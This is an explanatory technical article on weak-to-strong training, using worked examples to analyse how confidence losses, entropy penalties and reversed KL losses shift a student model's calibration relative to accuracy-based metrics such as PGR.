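# How confidence-promoting losses affect calibration in weak-to-strong training

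## What is weak-to-strong training, and what does it mean for a student to be calibrated?

Weak-to-strong training trains a capable machine-learning model on labels from a less capable model. It comes from research on human oversight of AI. Developers steer language models largely through human judgements of their outputs, which works while people can tell good outputs from bad ones. Once a model is much more capable than its judges, some of their judgements will be wrong, and they will not know which. This is hard to study directly because checking the results would take the judgement that people lack. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) therefore replaced the human with a small model and measured how well a larger model learned from it.

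Some versions of the method add a term to the training loss that rewards the larger model for confident predictions. This term can raise accuracy a great deal, but the usual measures of success in this field capture very little of its effect on the probabilities the model reports.

### The setup

The experiment takes three rounds of finetuning. First, the researchers finetune a small pretrained model, the weak supervisor, on true labels for half of a dataset. The weak supervisor then labels the other half, making some mistakes. Next, they finetune a larger pretrained model, the strong student, on those weak labels alone. Finally, they finetune a fresh copy of the larger model on true labels. The accuracy of that copy is called the ceiling, and it is a rough estimate of how well the larger model can do the task when trained on correct labels.

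Burns and colleagues ran this on 22 public language datasets, which they recast as yes/no questions with the two answers about equally common. They also used chess puzzles and the human preference comparisons used to train ChatGPT. The weak labels for the yes/no questions are soft labels, meaning the student receives the supervisor's probability, such as 0.7 for "yes", instead of a hardened label of "yes". The models belonged to the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude of pretraining compute. *Trust Functions* (2026) applies the same setup to open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

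The standard measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

Suppose the weak supervisor answers 70% of the test questions correctly, the student 80% and the ceiling model 90%. The student has closed 10 of the 20 points between supervisor and ceiling, so its PGR is 50%. PGR is 0% if the student only matches its supervisor and 100% if it matches the ceiling. In an image-recognition experiment by Burns and colleagues, the three accuracies were 56.6%, 64.2% and 74.9%, so the student closed 7.6 of 18.3 points, a PGR of 41.5%. On the language tasks, a GPT-4 student with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the gap with plain finetuning. On the preference comparisons, it usually recovered closer to 10%.

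Plain finetuning trains the student to reproduce the supervisor's errors as well as its correct answers. Burns and colleagues measured agreement, the share of test questions on which student and supervisor give the same answer, and often found it noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which is only possible if the student repeats some of the supervisor's mistakes. To counter this, they added a confidence loss, an extra term that pulls the student towards its own current answer even where the weak label contradicts it. They reasoned that a strong pretrained model already represents the task well, so training should let it depart from a wrong label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the term raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, and agreement fell mainly on the questions that the supervisor had got wrong. For smaller students, it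 did slightly worse than plain finetuning.

### Calibration, worked through on twenty predictions

A model is calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. Confidence here means the probability the model assigns to the answer it picks, so on a yes/no question it is never below 0.5. A model is overconfident when its confidence exceeds the share of its answers that are right, and underconfident when its confidence is below that share. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) points out that calibration is a property of groups of predictions. A single answer given with a confidence of 0.8 can be right or wrong without showing that the 0.8 was mistaken.

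Take three imaginary students that answer the same twenty yes/no questions. They give identical answers and differ only in their confidence.

| Questions | Weak supervisor | All three students | Confidence, sharp | Confidence, matched | Confidence, flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | right | right | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 11–15 | right | right | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
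| 16–17 | wrong | right | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 18–20 | wrong | wrong | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Each student gets 16 of 20 right (80%), and the supervisor gets 14 of 20. The sharp student's average confidence is 0.97, so it is overconfident by 17 percentage points.

**Expected calibration error (ECE)** makes that comparison within bins of predictions with similar confidence. It is the average absolute gap between a bin's accuracy and its average confidence, weighted by bin size. The sharp student has a confidence of 0.99 and an accuracy of 0.90 on the first ten questions, a gap of 0.09, and a confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.70 on the last ten, a gap of 0.25. The two bins are the same size, so its ECE is the mean of the gaps, 0.17. The matched student has no gap in either bin, so its ECE is zero.

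ECE is convenient, but it has known defects. Because it uses absolute gaps, it does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, as *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) notes. It also depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a student has confidence 0.99 on the first ten questions and gets nine right, then has confidence 0.61 on the last ten and gets seven right. It is overconfident on the first half and underconfident on the second, and with a separate bin for each half its ECE is 0.09. If all twenty predictions share one bin, the two errors cancel and the ECE is zero. ECE is also biased upward when bins contain few predictions, which Brom and Weigang give as one reason for reporting other scores alongside it.

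**The log score** is computed without bins. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true answer, averaged over questions, and lower is better. A right answer at 0.99 scores 0.01 and a wrong one at 0.99 scores 4.6. The sharp student's total over the twenty questions is 14.0, of which the four wrong answers account for 13.6. Its average is 0.70, compared with 0.47 for the matched student. Although the sharp student is right four times out of five, its score is slightly worse than the 0.69 that a model would get by answering 0.5 to everything.

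**Discrimination** is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of the scale of the numbers. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC or ROC AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The sharp student's 16 right and 4 wrong answers make 64 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 27 pairs and ties in 30, so the AUROC is (27 + 15)/64, or 0.66. A value of 0.5 means that confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones no better than chance.

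| Measure | Sharp | Matched | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement with weak supervisor | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| PGR, if the ceiling is 90% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| ECE | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| Log score | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

Calibration alone doesn't make a student's confidence useful. The flat student gives 0.80 to every answer and is right 80% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) makes the same point with a classifier that always outputs the overall frequency of "yes". The log score separates the flat student from the matched one because it depends on both calibration and discrimination.

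### What cross-entropy rewards

The log score is a proper scoring rule. A rule is proper if no report has a better expected score than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to the meteorologist Brier, who in 1950 wanted a score for weather forecasts that a dishonest forecaster could not game.

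A model minimizes its expected log score by reporting the true probability. Suppose "yes" is true with probability q and the model reports p. The expected score is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), and its slope in p is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)). The slope is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above q, so the minimum is at p = q. With q = 0.7, the expected score is 0.61 for a report of 0.7 and 0.93 for a report of 0.95. Expected accuracy, however, is 70% for every report above 0.5, so 0.7 is no better than 0.95 by that measure.

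The Brier score, the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome (1 or 0), is also strictly proper. Any two strictly proper rules have the same best possible forecast, but as Waghmare and Ziegel stress, they can rank imperfect forecasts differently. For example, the sharp student has a worse log score than the model that always answers 0.5, but a better Brier score (0.19 against 0.25). This is because the squared error of a confident mistake is never more than 1, while the log penalty has no upper limit.

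Cross-entropy, the standard training loss for classifiers, is the log score averaged over the training examples. When the training labels are true, a model minimizes its expected loss by reporting the true probability of "yes" for each input. A real network trained on a finite dataset can miss this minimum. Guo and colleagues observed that once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower the training loss further by raising its confidence. During part of one of their image-classification runs, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the log score on the same test data got worse.

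Training on weak labels changes which prediction minimizes the loss. The calculation is the same, but q is now the probability that the weak supervisor assigns to "yes". If the supervisor's soft label for some kind of input is 0.6, the loss is lowest when the student also predicts 0.6, whether the correct answer is "yes" for 90% of those inputs or only 20%. The loss is still a strictly proper scoring rule, but for predicting the supervisor's labels rather than the correct answers.

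If the supervisor is calibrated, 60% of the cases it labels 0.6 are "yes", and a student that imitates it perfectly is calibrated too. But that student also has the supervisor's accuracy, so its PGR is zero. Burns and colleagues make the same point about the limit of infinite data, and they attribute their positive results partly to training that stops well short of it. In their experiments, when the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy on the preference comparisons often rose at first and then dropped before the end of a single pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment, which requires true labels to identify, added about 15 percentage points to PGR. A later theoretical paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025), also links the student's expected advantage over its teacher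 to the misfit between the two. A student has to depart from its labels to improve on them, and once it does, cross-entropy against those labels no longer shows whether its probabilities are calibrated.

### Measures that do not register miscalibration

Accuracy depends only on which side of the threshold, usually 0.5, each prediction falls. The same is true of PGR, which is a ratio of differences between accuracies, and of agreement, which compares two sets of thresholded answers. Changing every probability above the threshold to 0.999 and every one below it to 0.001 would therefore leave all three metrics unchanged.

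Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 16.5% for a 110-layer image classifier. They then applied temperature scaling, which divides the logits (the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities) by a single fitted number. ECE fell to 1.3%, and no predicted class changed. Accuracy therefore stayed the same, so measuring it alone would not have shown that the original probabilities were poorly calibrated or that scaling improved them.

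AUROC does not measure calibration, because it uses only the order of the probabilities. Any strictly increasing transformation of the confidences leaves it unchanged, which is why the sharp and matched students tie at 0.66. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) gives the extreme case of a model whose highest confidence over 10,000 answers is 0.001 but which can still have a perfect AUROC. A model also does not have to sacrifice AUROC to be calibrated. In *Calibration of medical diagnostic classifier scores to the probability of disease*, Chen, Sahiner and colleagues (2016) showed with a counterexample that a perfectly calibrated model can have any AUROC between 0.5 and 1, contrary to an old claim that it cannot exceed 0.83.

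In practice, a method can do better on either one and worse on the other. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (Song, Li and Liu, 2026) tests methods that use a language model's reasoning so far to estimate whether its final answer will be right. On problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, one of these methods improved the Brier score by 0.18 over a moving-average baseline, but its AUROC was 0.11 below that of the best standard baseline.

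A jump in median PGR from 25% to nearly 80% is therefore equally compatible with a student like the matched one or the sharp one. Telling them apart requires scoring their probabilities against true labels.

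## What probability does the confidence loss teach a student to report?

The formula of the confidence loss determines which probability minimizes the training loss. That probability is usually further from 0.5 than the weak label, so even before the student's predictions are scored, the formula gives some indication of how confident they will be.

### The formula and its settings

Write f for the student's probability of "yes" on some input and q for the weak supervisor's soft label. Write h for the student's hardened prediction, which is 1 if f is above a threshold t and 0 otherwise. Burns and colleagues define the loss as a weighted sum of two cross-entropies:

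loss = (1 − α) · CE(f, q) + α · CE(f, h)

Here CE(f, y) = −y log f − (1 − y) log(1 − f). The first term pulls f towards the weak label and the second pulls it towards 0 or 1, with the confidence weight α setting the balance. Since cross-entropy is linear in the label y, the sum collapses into a single cross-entropy against a mixed label:

loss = CE(f, (1 − α) · q + α · h)

With α = 0.75, a weak label of 0.7 and a hardened prediction of 1, the student trains on a label of 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.925.

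Reed, Lee and colleagues (2014) had already used mixed labels in *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping*, for image datasets with wrong or missing labels. They called the version with hardened predictions "hard" bootstrapping. They reasoned that a model's predictions deserve more trust as it improves, so a label that conflicts with them should count for less. They also warned that too much scepticism about the labels could produce a "delusional agent". In their experiment on handwritten digits, the best weight on the model's own prediction was 0.2, far below the values Burns and colleagues chose.

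Burns and colleagues set the threshold t in each batch so that exactly half of the student's outputs lie above it, rather than fixing it at 0.5. With their batch size of 32, the 16 highest outputs harden to 1 and the other 16 to 0. A hardened prediction can therefore contradict the student's answer. If the batch median is 0.65, an output of 0.6 counts as "yes" in the evaluation but hardens to 0 in the loss.

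α starts at 0 and rises linearly over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest. During this warm-up the student learns mainly from the weak labels, before its own predictions make up much of the target. Xu and colleagues, who compared the loss with alternatives, remark that the warm-up needs careful tuning.

Implementations differ in how they set α and the threshold for hardening the student's outputs. Burns and colleagues released code with a warning that its settings are not exactly those of the paper. Its default α is 0.5. For the first 10% of steps, the code multiplies this by the fraction of training completed, so α rises to 0.05 and then jumps to 0.5. The code also replaces the batch median with a threshold based on the weak labels. If those labels average 0.3 in a batch, it hardens about 30% of the student's outputs to 1. The research group EleutherAI,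 which repeated the experiment with open models, used an α of 0.5 and the median of the latest 32 predictions.

### The optimum for a single input

Suppose that h is fixed and that training can set the output on one input without affecting any other. The loss is then ordinary cross-entropy with the label m = (1 − α)q + αh, so it is lowest when the student reports m itself:

f = (1 − α)q + α, if the prediction hardens to 1

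f = (1 − α)q, if it hardens to 0

| Weak label q | α = 0.5, h = 1 | α = 0.5, h = 0 | α = 0.75, h = 1 | α = 0.75, h = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.925 | 0.175 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.975 | 0.225 |

At α = 0.75, the outputs with h = 1 run from 0.75 (for q = 0) to 1 (for q = 1), and those with h = 0 run from 0 to 0.25, so no output lies between 0.25 and 0.75. For any α above 0.5, the gap runs from 1 − α to α. At α = 0.5, the two ranges meet.

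A student whose confidence never falls below 0.75 is overconfident on any group of inputs where it is right less than 75% of the time. Fully minimizing this loss with α = 0.75 could not produce the "matched" student from the twenty-question example, which gives 0.70 to the ten questions on which it gets seven right.

For a given h, a higher weak label still produces a higher output, but the differences between weak labels are multiplied by 1 − α. At α = 0.75 and h = 1, weak labels from 0.4 to 0.9 produce outputs from 0.85 to 0.975. The student also reports less confidence when it disagrees with its supervisor than when it agrees. If the weak label is 0.7, the student reports 0.925 confidence when it answers "yes" and 0.825 when it answers "no".

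### How an early prediction can settle the answer

The table gives two optima for each weak label, and the hardened prediction h determines which one applies. But h depends on f. For simplicity, we use a threshold of 0.5 and call an optimum self-consistent if hardening it returns the h that produced it.

For α of 0.5 or more, both optima are self-consistent for every weak label strictly between 0 and 1. With h = 1, the output is above α, so it hardens to 1 again. With h = 0, it is below 1 − α, so it hardens to 0 again. With α = 0.75, an input with a weak label of 0.9 can settle at 0.975 or at 0.225, depending on which side of the threshold the student's output is on when α becomes large. The output stays on that side unless training on other inputs moves it.

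At the smaller weight α = 0.2, which worked best for Reed and colleagues, the output with h = 1 is 0.8q + 0.2, which is above 0.5 only if q exceeds 0.375. The output with h = 0 is 0.8q, which is below 0.5 only if q is less than 0.625. When q is outside the range from 0.375 to 0.625, the weak label decides the answer, whatever the student predicted first.

α passes through all these stages during the warm-up. For a weak label of 0.9, the "no" optimum becomes self-consistent once 0.9(1 − α) drops to 0.5, at α = 0.44. If α rises linearly to 0.75 over the first 20% of training, it reaches 0.44 about 12% of the way through training. For a weak label of 0.7, the threshold is α = 0.29, which it reaches just under 8% of the way through. A student that still has the wrong answer at that point can keep it and become more confident in it.

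In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) call this confirmation bias: training on incorrect predictions raises confidence in them and leaves a model that tends to resist change. Part of their remedy was to warm up on images with true labels and keep a minimum number of such images in every batch. A weak-to-strong student has no true labels. Its first predictions come from its pretraining and the weak labels, so the method depends on the student already being more accurate than its supervisor by the time α is large.

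### Why real outputs need not reach the optimum

The calculation treats each input's output as if it could be adjusted independently. In a real network, all inputs share the same parameters and capacity is limited, so inputs with similar internal representations get similar outputs. If the hardened predictions for a group of such inputs include both classes, the best common output is an average of their targets, which can fall inside the gap.

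Using the batch median as the threshold also makes the gap less sharp, because an input's hardened prediction depends on which other inputs are in the batch. With batches of 32, an input at the 60th percentile of the student's outputs falls in the upper half of its batch about 87% of the time, and one at the 70th percentile does so about 99% of the time. An input whose prediction hardens to 1 in a fraction r of batches has an average target of (1 − α)q + αr. For an input at the 60th percentile with a weak label of 0.7, the average target is about 0.83, rather than the 0.925 it would be if the prediction always hardened to 1. Inputs close to the median can stay near 0.5.

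Training is also short. Burns and colleagues finetuned for two epochs on the language tasks, and the warm-up took up the first 40% of the first epoch. The gradient on the student's logit is proportional to f − m, so it shrinks as the output approaches its target. Burns and colleagues also stopped training early, at the point where the student best matched held-out weak labels, which may favour a checkpoint from before the confidence term has had its full effect.

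Nobody has worked out how these factors combine. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), a theoretical analysis of weak-to-strong training in a two-layer network, covers only students trained without the confidence loss and leaves that loss to future work. I would therefore read 0.925 as the value the loss pulls a student towards, not as a prediction of the measured value.

### What the distortion costs when the weak label is accurate

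Take a group of inputs with a weak label of 0.7, of which 70% really are "yes". This is a realistic starting point, since Burns and colleagues found their weak labels to be "typically well-calibrated". Suppose also that the student cannot tell which of these inputs are the "yes" cases. The right report is then 0.7, with an expected log score of 0.611 nats (a nat is the unit of a log score that uses natural logarithms). With α = 0.75 and h = 1, the student reports 0.925 instead, and the score becomes

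−0.7 ln 0.925 − 0.3 ln 0.075 = 0.832 nats

The student is still right 70% of the time, so it is overconfident by 22.5 percentage points. Its log score is worse than the 0.693 it would get by reporting 0.5. With α = 0.5, it reports 0.85 and scores 0.683, so most of the worsening comes from raising α above 0.5. If the prediction hardens to 0 at the larger α, the student reports 0.175 and scores 1.278.

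When the weak label q equals the true rate and h = 1, the excess confidence is α(1 − q), which is largest where the supervisor is least certain. At α = 0.75, the excess is 7.5 percentage points for a weak label of 0.9 and 37.5 points for a weak label of 0.5.

Plain imitation limits how far a student's calibration can drift from its supervisor's. *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound on this drift. For yes/no questions, the theorem implies that the two models' expected calibration errors differ by at most √(1 − e^(−d)), where d is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions. This divergence is the extra log score the student incurs on the weak labels compared with copying them exactly. As d goes to zero, the student's calibration error converges to the supervisor's.

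The confidence loss keeps d away from zero. For a weak label of 0.7 and a report of 0.925, d is 0.832 − 0.611 = 0.221, which gives a bound of 0.445. If the supervisor is perfectly calibrated, the theorem guarantees only that the student's calibration error is at most 44.5 points. That is about twice the actual error of 22.5 points, so the bound is too loose at this distance to be very reassuring.

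Burns and colleagues also tested a case close to this unfavourable one. They added the weak supervisor's answer to every prompt, which made its errors trivial to imitate. Average PGR was 0.002 with plain finetuning and 0.046 with the confidence loss, compared with roughly 0.2 and 0.8 on the original tasks. Such a student gains almost no accuracy over its supervisor, but the loss still pushes its probabilities towards 0 and 1.

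### When sharper probabilities are better calibrated

The opposite case occurs when the student can recognize the right answer but cannot predict its supervisor's mistakes. In another synthetic experiment, Burns and colleagues randomly flipped true labels until they were only as accurate as a weak model's labels. Simple classifiers trained on these noisy labels, using a larger model's internal representations, became substantially more accurate than the labels.

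Suppose 30% of the labels are flipped and a student recognizes every true "yes". The label is "yes" on 70% of those inputs, and the student cannot tell which labels are wrong, so reporting 0.7 minimizes cross-entropy. Because the student is always right on these inputs, it is underconfident by 30 points. With the confidence loss at α = 0.75, the same student reports 0.925, which is underconfident by only 7.5 points, and its log score improves from 0.357 to 0.078. These are the same two probabilities as in the example above where the loss did harm, and only the true rate has changed.

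Between these extremes there is a break-even point. Let a be the share of "yes" answers that are right on inputs where the student reports either 0.7 or 0.925. Moving from 0.7 to 0.925 gains ln(0.925/0.7) = 0.279 nats on each right answer and loses ln(0.3/0.075) = 1.386 nats on each wrong one. One wrong answer cancels the gain from about five right ones. The two reports have equal log scores when

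0.279a = 1.386(1 − a), so a = 0.833

The sharper report gets a better log score when accuracy is above about 83%. The break-even point for the absolute calibration gap is 81.25%, halfway between the two reports. The break-even point for the log score is slightly higher because the log score penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

| Report that copies the weak label | Report at α = 0.75, h = 1 | Break-even accuracy, log score | Break-even accuracy, absolute gap |
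|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 71% | 69% |
| 0.7 | 0.925 | 83% | 81% |
| 0.9 | 0.975 | 95% | 94% |

A student therefore has to be considerably more accurate than the weak label implies before this much sharpening improves its calibration. Real students probably fall between the two synthetic extremes. Burns and colleagues found that larger students repeat fewer of their supervisor's errors than smaller ones, even though the training objective rewards imitation and larger students have more capacity to imitate. So underconfidence under plain finetuning is most plausible for the largest students, which are also the ones trained with α = 0.75.

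The student reports different confidence when it agrees with its supervisor than when it contradicts it, so overall accuracy alone can't show whether it is calibrated. Suppose a balanced task where every weak label is 0.7 or 0.3, the supervisor is right 70% of the time, the student is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. They agree on 62% of inputs, where the student is right 90% of the time and reports 0.925, which is nearly calibrated. On the other 38%, it is right only 63% of the time but reports 0.825, so almost all of its overconfidence is in the answers that contradict the supervisor.

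Shared errors can reverse this pattern. In the twenty-question example, the student is right on 14 of the 18 questions where it agrees with its supervisor (78%) and on both questions where they differ.

One can also turn the formula round and ask which α would make the report correct. If the student is right with frequency a where the weak label gives its answer a probability of q, the calibrated choice is

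α = (a − q) / (1 − q)

For q = 0.7, this gives an α of 0 if the student is right 70% of the time, 0.33 at 80% and 0.67 at 90%. An α of 0.75 is correct only at 92.5%. Setting α in advance therefore means assuming how accurate the student will be, for all inputs at once. Burns and colleagues tuned their methods for accuracy, using smaller models and eight of the datasets, and did not choose α for calibration.

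### What happens when "yes" is rarer than the threshold assumes

The batch-median threshold also assumes that half the answers in the whole dataset are "yes". Burns and colleagues made this true of their data. If one class made up more than 55% of a dataset, they randomly dropped examples until the classes were equal, and they balanced the test sets too. Arazo and colleagues made a similar assumption for a similar reason. Early in training, a network can lower its loss by putting everything in one class, so they penalized departures from equal class shares.

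If the true share is different, the threshold shifts the average probability. Half of the hardened predictions are 1 by construction, so at the optimum the student's average output is

(1 − α) × (average weak label) + α × 0.5

If 20% of cases are "yes" and the supervisor is calibrated, a student trained with α = 0.75 reports an average "yes" probability of 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.425, more than twice the true frequency. With α = 0.5, the average is 0.35.

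Suppose 40 of 200 inputs are "yes". The supervisor gives a label of 0.8 to 40 inputs, of which 32 are "yes", and 0.05 to the other 160, of which 8 are "yes". The student ranks the 40 inputs labeled 0.8 highest but orders the other 160 no better than chance. The median threshold then hardens the top 100 outputs to 1, although only 40 inputs are "yes", and 60 of those 100 outputs have a weak label of 0.05.

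| Inputs | Truly "yes" | Weak label | Report, median threshold | Report, threshold from weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 32 (80%) | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 60 | 3 (5%) | 0.05 | 0.76 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 5 (5%) | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Average report | 20% | 0.20 | 0.425 | 0.20 |
| Accuracy | | 92% | 65% | 92% |
| Log score | | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.31 |

The median threshold turns 60 inputs that are almost all "no" into fairly confident "yes" answers. In this example, the distortion is large enough to lower accuracy from 92% to 65%. A milder imbalance, or a student whose outputs do not reach the optimum, could distort the probabilities without changing many answers.

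The last column uses the rule in the released code, which sets the share of hardened "yes" predictions equal to the average weak label. Burns and colleagues recommend this in a footnote for unbalanced data. At the optimum, the student's average report then equals the average weak label, because both parts of the mixed label have that average. The individual reports are still too extreme, which is why the log score is 0.31 rather than 0.26. The average report matches the true share of "yes" cases here because the average weak label does. If the supervisor's labels averaged 30% when the true share was 20%, the student's reports would also average 30%.

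In the balanced experiments, balancing had little or no effect on most datasets and a large benefit on a few. Burns and colleagues also tried simpler confidence terms, which push predictions away from 0.5 without a hardened label. They report negative results for confidence losses on highly unbalanced data or without rebalancing.

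## Do entropy penalties and reversed losses have the same effect?

Besides hardening the student's prediction, a loss can reward confidence by penalizing the entropy of that prediction or by swapping the student and supervisor in the cross-entropy. Both tend to sharpen the student's probabilities, but the entropy penalty amplifies the student's current answer, while reversed cross-entropy amplifies the supervisor's.

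### The entropy penalty

Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. For a yes/no question it is H(f) = −f ln f − (1 − f) ln(1 − f), which is 0.693 nats at f = 0.5 and falls to 0 as f approaches 0 or 1. The penalty adds it to the imitation loss:

loss = (1 − α) · CE(f, q) + α · H(f)

EleutherAI tested this loss and found no convincing gain over plain cross-entropy. They note that it is the confidence loss with the student's prediction f left soft. The target is then (1 − α)q + αf, and CE(f, f) is the entropy H(f).

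At the optimum the slope in f is zero, so (1 − α)(f − q) = α · f(1 − f) · logit f, where logit f = ln(f/(1 − f)) is the log-odds of the prediction. Dividing by 1 − α gives

f = q + (α/(1 − α)) · f(1 − f) · logit f

The extra term is positive when f is above 0.5 and negative when it is below, so it moves the optimum away from 0.5. At α = 0.5, a weak label of 0.7 leads to a report of about 0.90, and a label of 0.9 to about 0.98. The hardened loss moves these reports less, to 0.85 and 0.95, when the student agrees with the label. Close to 0.5, the hardened loss has the larger effect. For a label of exactly 0.5, it gives 0.75 or 0.25, while the entropy penalty gives 0.5.

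With the entropy penalty at α = 0.5, each weak label has one optimum, on the same side of 0.5 as the label, so a student that reached it would never disagree with its supervisor's answer. A second optimum can appear only when α exceeds 0.5. At α = 0.75, a weak label of 0.5 leads the student to about 0.94 or 0.06, and a label of 0.7 leads it to about 0.97 or 0.10, depending on where it starts. Labels above about 0.87 have only the "yes" optimum. Under the hardened loss with the same weight, a student can keep answering "no" even when the weak label is 0.9. The entropy penalty therefore protects better against the student's early mistakes but worse against the supervisor's confident ones.

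The two losses also pull hardest on the student's logit at different values of f. The penalty's pull is α · f(1 − f) · logit f, which is zero at f = 0.5 and peaks at about 0.22α near f = 0.82. The hardened term's pull is strongest at f = 0.5, where it is 0.5α.

The entropy penalty works only if gradients flow through the student's own prediction in the target. If the code treats that prediction as a constant, the gradient of CE(f, f) with respect to the logit is f − f = 0, leaving plain imitation with a smaller step. The hardened loss is unaffected because a prediction rounded to 0 or 1 passes no gradient in either case.

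Burns and colleagues tried two simpler confidence terms, this entropy penalty and a squared penalty, −(f − 0.5)². (Their printed entropy term has the wrong sign and would be lowest at 0.5, but their description makes the intention clear.) Both helped in preliminary experiments that trained only a linear classifier on frozen representations, but in full finetuning they generally did worse than the hardened loss. The squared penalty is milder than the entropy penalty. With the same weighting at α = 0.5, a weak label of 0.7 leads to a prediction of 0.80.

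They also tried a target proportional to the product of the weak and strong probabilities, which they treated as a constant. Multiplying probabilities adds their log-odds. If the student and the weak label both give a probability of 0.7, the target is 0.84, and once the student reaches 0.84, the target rises to 0.93. This continues, so the student can settle only at 1. In preliminary runs on two language tasks, this loss beat plain finetuning but did poorly compared with the hardened loss. Unsurprisingly, a version with the geometric mean gave no boost, because averaging the log-odds makes the weak label's probability q the only stable value, as in plain imitation.

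### Reverse KL and reverse cross-entropy

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence depends on the order of the two distributions it compares:

forward KL = q ln(q/f) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − f))

reverse KL = f ln(f/q) + (1 − f) ln((1 − f)/(1 − q))

Forward KL weights each answer by the supervisor's probability, so it heavily penalizes a student that gives almost no probability to an answer with substantial probability under the supervisor. Reverse KL weights each answer by the student's probability, so the penalty is heavy when the student gives substantial probability to an answer with almost none under the supervisor. Both are zero only at f = q, so for a single input, reversing the KL divergence does not make the optimal prediction sharper.

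Ordinary cross-entropy is forward KL plus the entropy of the weak label, which is a constant. Reverse cross-entropy is reverse KL plus the entropy of the student, which is not:

−f ln q − (1 − f) ln(1 − q) = reverse KL + H(f)

Reverse cross-entropy is a straight line in f with slope −logit q, where q is the weak label. It is lowest at f = 1 if q is above 0.5 and at f = 0 if q is below 0.5, so a weak label of 0.51 has the same optimum as one of 0.99. Reverse cross-entropy therefore promotes confidence more strongly than the confidence loss does.

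Advocates of reversed losses present them as a defence against noisy labels. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts weak supervision with ordinary distillation, where a strong teacher's smaller probabilities carry useful information, such as that a cat looks more like a tiger than like a dog. A weak supervisor's smaller probabilities may be noise, so the paper recommends reversed losses, which concentrate on the supervisor's confident predictions. The argument is weaker for yes/no questions, where the only smaller probability is one minus the larger one.

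Reverse KL can still sharpen a student that cannot fit every label. Suppose the student cannot distinguish two equally common kinds of input, and the weak labels give "yes" a probability of 0.95 for one and 0.3 for the other. Cross-entropy is lowest when the student predicts the average label, 0.625, which is the true frequency of "yes" if the supervisor is calibrated. Reverse KL is lowest when the student predicts 0.74, the probability given by the average of the log-odds, and reverse cross-entropy is lowest when it predicts 1.

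Zucchet and Linderman (2026) studied this difference in language models in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*. They proved that a student trained to a stationary point of forward KL has more entropy than its teacher on average, by exactly the divergence that remains between them. When they distilled three larger models into one with 0.6 billion parameters, forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it in every case. In a toy model, however, reverse KL also raised entropy once the task became too hard for the student. These experiments used strong teachers and a small student, so the effect sizes may not carry over to weak-to-strong training. Forward and reverse KL give nearly the same gradients if the student can match its teacher and starts close to it.

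Lower entropy does not necessarily mean worse calibration. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured the confidence that models state in words after self-distillation, where the teacher is the same model with extra information in its prompt, such as a worked solution. Mean confidence rose in all eight comparisons, but accuracy rose more, so the gap between them shrank each time, though every student remained overconfident. With one method, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on science questions rose from 31% to 49%, and its gap fell from 59 to 48 points. Zhang and colleagues describe the training loss as reverse KL, but they attribute the overconfidence to the teacher's extra information. Zucchet and Linderman report that the original code for the method in this example uses forward KL, contrary to the method's paper. These results are therefore weak evidence about how the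 direction of the KL divergence affects calibration.

### Mixed losses, and how they compare

Symmetric cross-entropy, a 2019 proposal for noisy labels, is a weighted sum of the reverse and ordinary versions, with weights λ₁ and λ₂. Its optimum satisfies

f = q + (λ₁/λ₂) · f(1 − f) · logit q

This is the entropy-penalty equation with the supervisor's log-odds in place of the student's. Across the five pairs of weights that Xu and colleagues tried, a weak label of 0.7 leads to student probabilities from 0.72 to 0.97.

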